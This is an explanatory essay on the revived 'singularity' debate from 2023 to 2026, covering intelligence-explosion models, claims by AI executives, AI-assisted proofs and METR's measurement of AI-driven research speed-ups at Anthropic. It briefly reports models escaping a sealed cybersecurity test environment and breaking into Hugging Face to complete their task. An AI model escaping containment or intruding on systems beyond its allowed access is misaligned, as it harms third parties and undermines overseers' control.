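AI companies already have some of the facts that modelers need. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The researchers found no public data on how much computing the companies use to run AI systems for research. Disagreement over these matters persists partly because the figures are private.

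Fisher and Severini are more convincing about what people do when there are too few data. Thorstad treats hyperbolic growth as extraordinary, but someone who starts from Roodman's figures for the past 12,000 years may find it less surprising. Similarly, anyone who doubts that more researchers bring faster growth will find the American productivity data unpersuasive. With so few data, a person's view of history can determine how much evidence they demand. This explains part of the dispute, but not why Whitfill and Wu got conflicting results from the same data.

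### What the models still rule out

The models cannot predict a speed, but they show that several common arguments are wrong and that some combinations of beliefs are impossible.

Good was wrong to assume that automating all AI research guarantees an explosion, because r may be below 1. Slow progress by human researchers does not rule out an explosion either, because better software could let the same chips run more AI researchers, but it does not create more human ones.

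The most definite result comes from Whitfill and Wu, who show that software cannot improve explosively if the number of chips is fixed, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing for experiments stays below 1, and research gets harder as software improves. Someone who expects an explosion has to reject at least one of these conditions. Rejecting the last is not very plausible, because if research became easier with every improvement, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

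The equations also show why early observations may not reveal which path AI is on. In the two cases at the start of this section, software becomes 3.7 times as efficient after two years if r is 0.83, and 4.8 times as efficient if r is 1.44. Existing estimates of how much AI software improves in a year differ by more than that.

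## 2023 to 2026: new AI capabilities and the return of the word

While economists were still arguing over their models, the heads of several AI companies said that the singularity was near or had already begun. They seldom explained what they meant by the term, but outsiders could check some of the achievements that made them confident.

### From ChatGPT to "in the singularity"

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. By June 2023, according to Axios, Silicon Valley's thinkers and entrepreneurs were obsessed with the singularity. Axios rated the threat as minimal, partly because it thought a machine capable of bringing about the singularity might need quantum computers or nuclear fusion. Both were years away, but AI's later achievements did not require either.

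Newport, a computer scientist, writes in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that after ChatGPT, people who had spent years asking what would happen if somebody built superintelligence began to assume that somebody would. He thinks they took a vague sense of rapid progress as proof that they had been right all along. A reader who researches AI safety and shares his doubt that language models lead to superintelligence replied that people routinely plan for things that may or may not happen within 20 years.

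In 2024, Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a sequel to his 2005 book, and kept his dates of 2029 and 2045.

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called people's use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but did not claim that AI could improve itself unaided. Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate on social media about the essay.

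The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that in May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk went further in July, writing on X, "We are in the Singularity." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that Musk had said much the same that January, in 2025 and as far back as 2017.

Altman made his best-known statement in an interview that the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026: "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). He added that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment over lunch without taking it very seriously. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped from a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that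 hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them complete the test.

### Which singularity they meant

Altman's 2025 essay draws on all three schools that Yudkowsky had separated. The event horizon comes from Vinge, and the picture of progress as "one smooth curve" comes from Kurzweil. Altman's remark that progress would be very different if AI did a decade's worth of research in a year is a modest version of Good's intelligence explosion.

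As Yudkowsky had warned, these ideas do not fit together well. Nobody should be able to see far past an event horizon, yet Altman forecast that AI systems would produce novel insights in 2026, that robots might work in the real world in 2027, and that family life would still be fairly ordinary in the 2030s. If machines began to do ten years of research in one, progress would speed up sharply instead of following the smooth curve.

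Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Altman's gradual transformation with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version. But Kurzweil's curve contains no break, so their views are closer than this contrast suggests. Altman even repeats Kelly's observation that an exponential always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and uses it to reassure readers that the change will feel manageable. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the same observation in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, but concludes that feeling that we have reached a turning point is very poor evidence that we have. Seth's use of the observation is better, because if Altman is right about the curve, its shape doesn't make July 2026 special.

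Musk means something different again. On 22 November 2026 he announced that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. Such a system resembles the machine in Good's definition, but Musk did not mention machines designing better machines. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence.

In remarks to Business Insider that appear in The Week, Bostrom is more sympathetic to the idea of an unnoticed singularity. Someone who falls into a large black hole can cross the event horizon while everything around them still looks the same. If people could cross the singularity's event horizon without noticing, neither the ordinariness of daily life nor Altman's sense of the moment would be evidence of whether they had crossed it. Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. Current systems cannot keep learning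 as they work, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

### A test of learning and a run of proofs

ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to the ability that Bostrom finds lacking. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation designed it to measure whether an AI system can work out how to solve visual problems unlike those in its training. The best model had scored 30.2% by 24 July 2026, while humans generally score close to 100%, according to Live Science.

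By early September that score was out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing companies, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own method of managing what the model keeps in context. Doubling the best score in six weeks is impressive, but the 37-point gap between the two results shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. Also, a system that solves new puzzles during a test does not necessarily remember afterwards what it learned.

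The mathematics results of 2026 are stronger evidence, because anyone with the right skills can check a proof without trusting the company behind it. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes these results. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's top model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebraic geometry. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once.

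Some of these claims were narrower or less certain than others. OpenAI's September result covered a version of the problem in which an outside force pushes the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related papers the same day, and a dispute over credit followed. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American (2026) that the company had not used the pair's proofs to prompt its models. A computer had checked proofs for many of the October papers, but OpenAI said the others could contain errors, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

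The most famous result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, which states that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. If the hypothesis is true, the prime numbers follow a much more regular pattern than anyone has been able to prove. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Scientific American* that this was further evidence that AI could do interesting research as well as solve specific problems it is given.

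On 20 November Alpöge published a full proof, which he said he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to make sure that this statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

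Volunteers did this within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
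4. Several proof checkers, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Sutherland also checked it on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks.

Official recognition of the proof will take longer. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, but only for one family of functions.

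Alpöge's account makes it hard to say how much of the work Claude did. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One step of that proof fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced it with a chain of transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and admits that he does not yet understand parts of the argument. When he asked Claude to write the proof out in words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called unreadable. He has not published his prompts or the amount of computing he used.

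For the same reason, the three months between Claude's failure and the proof do not measure how fast the model improved. In the later attempt, an expert who had wanted to solve the problem since childhood steered Claude. The proof still shows that an expert working with AI can now do mathematics that nobody had managed in 167 years. It is much weaker evidence about technology, since the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out. Proving a theorem about prime numbers also does not make Claude better at designing its successor.

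### What the critics dispute

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus considers several definitions of the singularity and argues that none has been met. He says that progress is not beyond human control, because people can still switch the machines off, and that humans have not merged with computers. He does not think we have reached an unpredictable future yet, and he calls the claim that we have built Good's ultraintelligent machine laughable. He had earlier listed ten tasks that a machine as good as the best humans should manage, including writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality discoveries, and by his count AI could do at most two.

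Marcus wrote this before the Riemann proof, which might improve the score a little, although a human expert guided the work. He also cites companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people. This is good evidence that AI cannot do every job, but weaker evidence about AI research, which could speed up inside a few companies long before employment figures showed it.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied similarly to Musk's November post. He noted that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots cannot match an untrained eight-year-old. These limits are strong evidence against the claim that undeniable superintelligence has arrived. They do not rule out an intelligence explosion, which requires skill at AI research but not at driving.

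Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, make two further objections. The first is that a language model cannot make itself smarter. Its internal settings are frozen once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and people must organise another training run to produce a better one. These facts are correct, but Good's machine designs a better machine without having to alter itself. If AI systems did most of the work on each new model, the loop could operate even though every model stayed frozen after training.

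Their second objection is that human and machine intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so asking which is more intelligent makes no sense. This is a good reason to distrust statements like Musk's. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require an overall ranking, and people can test AI's skill at AI research separately.

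Several critics also dispute what happened at Hugging Face. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed incompetent network security. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could still shut them down. The incident is worrying evidence about control, but it is irrelevant to Good's feedback loop because the models were breaking into a company, not building better models.

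Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up". Crowcroft, whose objection has more substance, accepts that AI is slowly becoming the main means of improving AI, but says that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and that programmers have done so since the first compilers. The strength of his objection depends on whether AI differs from a compiler in a way that matters.

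### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* contains the most careful recent answer to that question. Alan Chan and Sören Mindermann wrote it with 20 colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to create deep learning. Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the 2009 panel that doubted an intelligence explosion, is also a co-author. He and his colleagues claim only that one is possible and deserves urgent attention, so his co-authorship does not show that he now expects one.

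Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software, where feedback is quickest. They would reply to Crowcroft that a compiler speeds up one part of a programmer's job. But as AI takes over more of the tasks in AI research, each improvement in AI speeds up more of the process that produces the next one.

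They also estimate how many AI researchers a company could add. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI researchers as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's models.

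Chan and colleagues estimate how fast progress might become by averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. They assume that AI does all the research and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does now. Each later doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today, so what now takes a year takes around five weeks.

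The result is fragile because two of the three estimates have 90% ranges that extend below 1, one of them as low as 0.38. If r were 0.9 and λ stayed the same, progress after 17 months would be about 30% slower than at the start. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates may be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains credited to better software may have come from bigger computers. The estimates could also be too low, for instance because the data mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

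Training time is another difficulty. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies might get around this by improving the same model repeatedly or by finding more efficient ways to train, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either could help. Training data may also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can quickly check the answers, but in biology they may have to wait for experiments.

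That difference helps explain why the most impressive results of 2026 came from mathematics, and it is a reason not to expect similar results in other fields. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general.

They judged that an explosion had not begun because AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger one, though newer systems were probably getting close. So two months after Altman said the world was in the singularity, a researcher at his own company co-wrote a paper concluding that it was not, in Good's sense of the word. The paper recommends that governments prepare before the threshold is reached and require AI companies to provide data that would show whether it is approaching.

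### Whether the revival will last

Commercial interest is an obvious reason to distrust talk of the singularity. Marcus treats outlandish claims as part of a chief executive's job, and Crowcroft accuses Musk and the AI companies of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". In July, such talk also made a security failure sound like a milestone. Riemer and Peter complain that saying the models went rogue excuses OpenAI's engineering.

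Motive is a poor guide to whether a claim is true, though. Huang sells the chips the industry runs on, yet he rejects the singularity. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Alpöge published his proof the next day. He called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it was false. Anyone can run the code to check the mathematics. If someone declares that the singularity has arrived but offers no definition or test, readers have only that person's credibility to go on.

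Musk had also promised AGI by 2025, which makes his claim less credible. Most of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 had failed too, and Axios noted in 2023 that the debate comes in waves. But some recent forecasts have been too cautious. Some forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. In October 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested that humans and AI might settle it by 2050, and Alpöge published his proof the following month.

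The present wave also differs from that of 2005 because people can now use the kind of machines that Kurzweil's audience had to imagine. Belief that AI can do serious intellectual work therefore no longer depends on extrapolating from past trends. That belief will probably last, but the word "singularity" is less likely to, because its users still disagree about what it means, as they did when the Singularity Institute gave it up.

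Altman's essay gives another reason to doubt the word. He predicted that people would quickly get used to each new wonder, and people seldom call something they are used to a singularity. His emphasis has varied since July. In November, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports, he said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four, and he opposed any gradual handover of control to machines. On 1 December he told an Amazon conference that progress had accelerated sharply during 2026 and would do so again in 2027. He called it a "new renaissance", according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*.

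## 2025 to 2026: is AI already speeding up progress?

Even the sceptics of 2026 accepted that AI helps with AI research. They disagreed with the AI companies about how much it speeds up the research, and whether that help can grow quickly enough to keep progress accelerating. Most of the available measurements address only part of this disagreement. If test scores start rising faster, progress has sped up, but AI may not be the cause. Counts of AI-written code measure how much AI is used, which may not make improvements arrive any sooner.

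### Capability trends

METR designed its time horizon to put weak and strong AI systems on one scale. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR combined three sets of tasks and ranked the tasks by how long they take a human expert. One set has 66 small steps of software work lasting 1 to 30 seconds. Another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The time horizon usually reported is the length of task that a system completes half the time.

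By this measure, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 about three and a half hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it revised its tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. Later estimates by several groups are closer to four months, or eightfold growth a year.

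The speed-up may have come from companies expanding reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, rather than from AI doing research. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, expected the speed-up to end in 2026 or 2027 because this stage could not keep growing so quickly. While it takes 1% of a company's computing power, the company can expand it thirtyfold without buying many more chips. Once it takes half, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power.

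METR cannot say whether the slowdown has begun, because its tasks are no longer hard enough to show the limits of the most capable systems. In spring 2026 it could estimate the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score for each model and can still measure stronger systems. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. The public index shows one acceleration, in 2024, and steady growth since. But capability has no natural unit, so steady growth in the index doesn't necessarily mean that abilities are growing steadily.

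That acceleration came in 2024, which makes it hard to credit to AI. Anthropic says that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its products and systems before February 2025. If other companies were similar, human researchers produced the acceleration with little help from AI. A later speed-up could also have causes other than AI.

### Work that AI does inside the laboratories

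According to internal figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged that May. Code merged per engineer was steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

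Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. Machines may also write longer programs than people would for the same purpose. And writing code is only one part of AI research, which also requires people to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish.

In September Anthropic published a measure closer to research itself. The company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was possible by the end of that year.

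However, the share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up a project. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, the whole project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, since AI also takes time, or larger, since people also use AI for the work they still lead. Another weakness of Todd's extrapolation is that the easiest work to hand over probably went first.

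OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to do. But in OpenAI's data, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. Naam used OpenAI's figures to argue that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, and the writer Theo Jaffee made a similar point.

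This counts against full automation but not against acceleration, because an assistant that needs correcting every few hours can still save a researcher days of work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used Anthropic's best internal model in October rated themselves about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a model called Mythos 5. The ratings came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a gain for one person doesn't mean an equal gain for the company.

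METR (2026) had already objected in May to a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such things.

### Developers and software outside the laboratories

That earlier research was a randomised trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use early-2025 AI tools.

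The tools slowed them down. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results look like this:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| AI experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| The programmers' own forecast | 76 minutes |
| The programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured time | 119 minutes |

Because the trial assigned AI tools at random, it gives much better evidence of cause and effect than a survey or a trend. But its scope is narrow. The programmers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add, and most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The 19% slowdown is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of tools in late 2026. The programmers also misjudged the effect, believing just afterward that AI had saved them a fifth of their time when they had lost about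 that much. This error is more likely to have lasted, because it concerns people's judgment rather than the software.

Even when AI speeds up programming, users may see little more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. One would expect this gap if testing, design and decisions about what to build now limited releases. A leading AI company could do better than these developers, because its researchers can use an improvement without finding new customers.

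Revenue is another sign of usefulness, since customers are unlikely to keep paying for tools that don't help them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But Todd also noted that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew at a faster rate. Suppose one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

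Total factor productivity would be the broadest test, but it may respond late and unevenly. The economics writer Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that a new technology usually does little for an industry until it becomes useful enough to adopt, and that productivity there then rises quickly for a short time. He cites research that found this pattern with electric power and computer-controlled machines. If he is right, AI could improve steadily for years while national productivity hardly moves, and then raise productivity in one industry after another. Weak productivity figures in 2026 would therefore be poor evidence of how fast AI itself was improving.

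### What METR found at Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research by a large amount, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read and which gave a central estimate of just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

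A twofold speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and the use of AI, but did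 not try the unreleased models themselves. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The result depends a good deal on which models one includes.

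| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to the pace before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Much of the higher figure comes from three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. They do make it less likely, but they cover only a few months, and no outsider has tested them.

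METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Only the first explanation would make 1.9 an overestimate. One company can also improve faster than the field for a while by catching up with the leaders, so a doubling of Anthropic's pace would not by itself mean that AI as a whole was advancing twice as fast.

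METR lists further reasons it could be wrong in either direction. AECI uses tasks that a computer or a language model can mark, and progress on messier work may be slower. But some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment, and AECI has at times understated the growth in models' real-world effects. Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani also mention disagreement within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

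Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument, but it means that the most important measurement of 2026 depends on trusting METR. McCandlish also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model, and he promised a separate report from Anthropic.

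METR did have some independence. It set its own methods and contradicted the company's public risk report. Its staff had also expected less, because they thought diminishing returns made a marked acceleration unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside METR, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Several forecasters moved their predictions earlier after the report appeared. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* discusses new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, and from Paul Christiano, who now expected very rapid progress very soon. These changes show how much weight informed people give to METR, but they are not additional evidence, because the forecasters were responding to the same report.

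### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Since METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, this implies that Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI.

The public part of the argument consists mostly of ruling out other explanations for the acceleration. METR was confident that the amount of computing used to train models had not begun to grow faster. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. This reasoning can fail if it overlooks another cause, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The 2024 rise in the ECI also shows that progress can speed up without much help from AI.

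Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes a cause that METR's test of training computing does not cover. Researchers need computing power to try out their ideas as well as to train the finished models. He borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

Research labour includes work by people and by AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a good reason to buy them more computing for experiments, because their extra ideas are no use until tested. If labour and research computing both double, progress also doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and computing for the rest. If other causes explain a fifth of the total, as in METR's guess, labour's share falls to 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half, and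 says this does not depend on the exact formula.

Tadepalli's argument gives regulators a reason to consider restricting computing for research, but it is less helpful for deciding what caused the acceleration. If Anthropic bought the extra computing only because AI had made its researchers so productive, one could fairly credit AI with the gains from both the computing and the productivity. Tadepalli counts what each input contributed, while someone interested in feedback would ask what would have happened without the AI, so the two could agree on every figure and still credit AI with different shares of the acceleration.

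The formula also provides a check on the staff polls. If researchers were really 12 times as productive and research computing stayed the same, progress would be 3.9 times as fast, which is more than even the 3 times that METR thought possible. Researchers would need to be only 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of progress. Either the staff overestimated how much AI helps them, as the programmers in the trial did, or much of their extra work did little to improve the models.

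### How strong the feedback is

A company can work twice as fast without being near an intelligence explosion. If AI doubles the speed of research and the next generation of AI doesn't speed it up further, progress continues at the new pace. An explosion requires each generation to raise the speed again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates the strength of the feedback from better models to better research. It does not ask whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because the answer depends on the definition (METR, 2026). Some people use the term for any such feedback, and others only for growth faster than exponential or research with no human input, so it began long ago by the loosest definition but has not begun by the strictest.

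Like a chain reaction, the feedback sustains itself if its strength is above 1; otherwise it only adds to progress that comes from elsewhere. Two of the paper's co-authors write in the note that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up improvements in algorithms. They call their estimates a very loose first draft. They can think of many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, such as shortages of data or computing, or AI skills that help only with algorithms. They find none of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

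Naam gave a more definite answer in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, where he calculated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, the loop's present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. At a steady strength of 0.2, an improvement of 1 unit leads to another 0.2 units, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. At 0.1, the total is 1.11. So in the long run, a loop of this strength would speed up progress by about 11% to 25%.

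METR's guess implies a stronger loop. Anthropic's pace was twice the old one with AI and would have been 1.2 times the old one without it, so AI made progress about 1.67 times as fast. The loop would need a strength of 0.4 to produce a lasting speedup of that size, and it would still have to become 2.5 times as strong to sustain itself.

This comparison is rough. A company that has just learned to delegate work to AI makes some one-time gains, and METR's figure could overstate the feedback by including them. It could also understate the feedback, because a loop takes time to build up and AI was still taking over more of the work. But the comparison shows that the two positions are closer than they seem. METR's report supports the view that faster acceleration later is a significant risk, but its central figures do not show that the threshold has been passed.

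Part of the disagreement between Naam and METR is about data. Naam saw no acceleration in the public record, and the best ECI score supports him, since it rose at about the same rate throughout the period he described. He published two months before METR reported on Anthropic's unreleased models, and he said that he could be wrong and that better data were needed. If those models are as good as their scores, one of his reasons for doubt no longer applies, at least to Anthropic.

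His other reason, diminishing returns, is as much an assumption about the future as a finding. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam applied it to large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. He collected experiments in which adding agents sped up the solving of many problems but soon stopped making harder problems solvable. This affects how to read Chan and colleagues' calculation that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. If most of those researchers would have the same ideas, their number is a poor guide to the speed of research. But Naam admits that he has little experimental data, and that agents might learn to divide up problems better. His extrapolation from small groups of agents to a billion is at least as uncertain as extrapolating a trend in benchmark scores.

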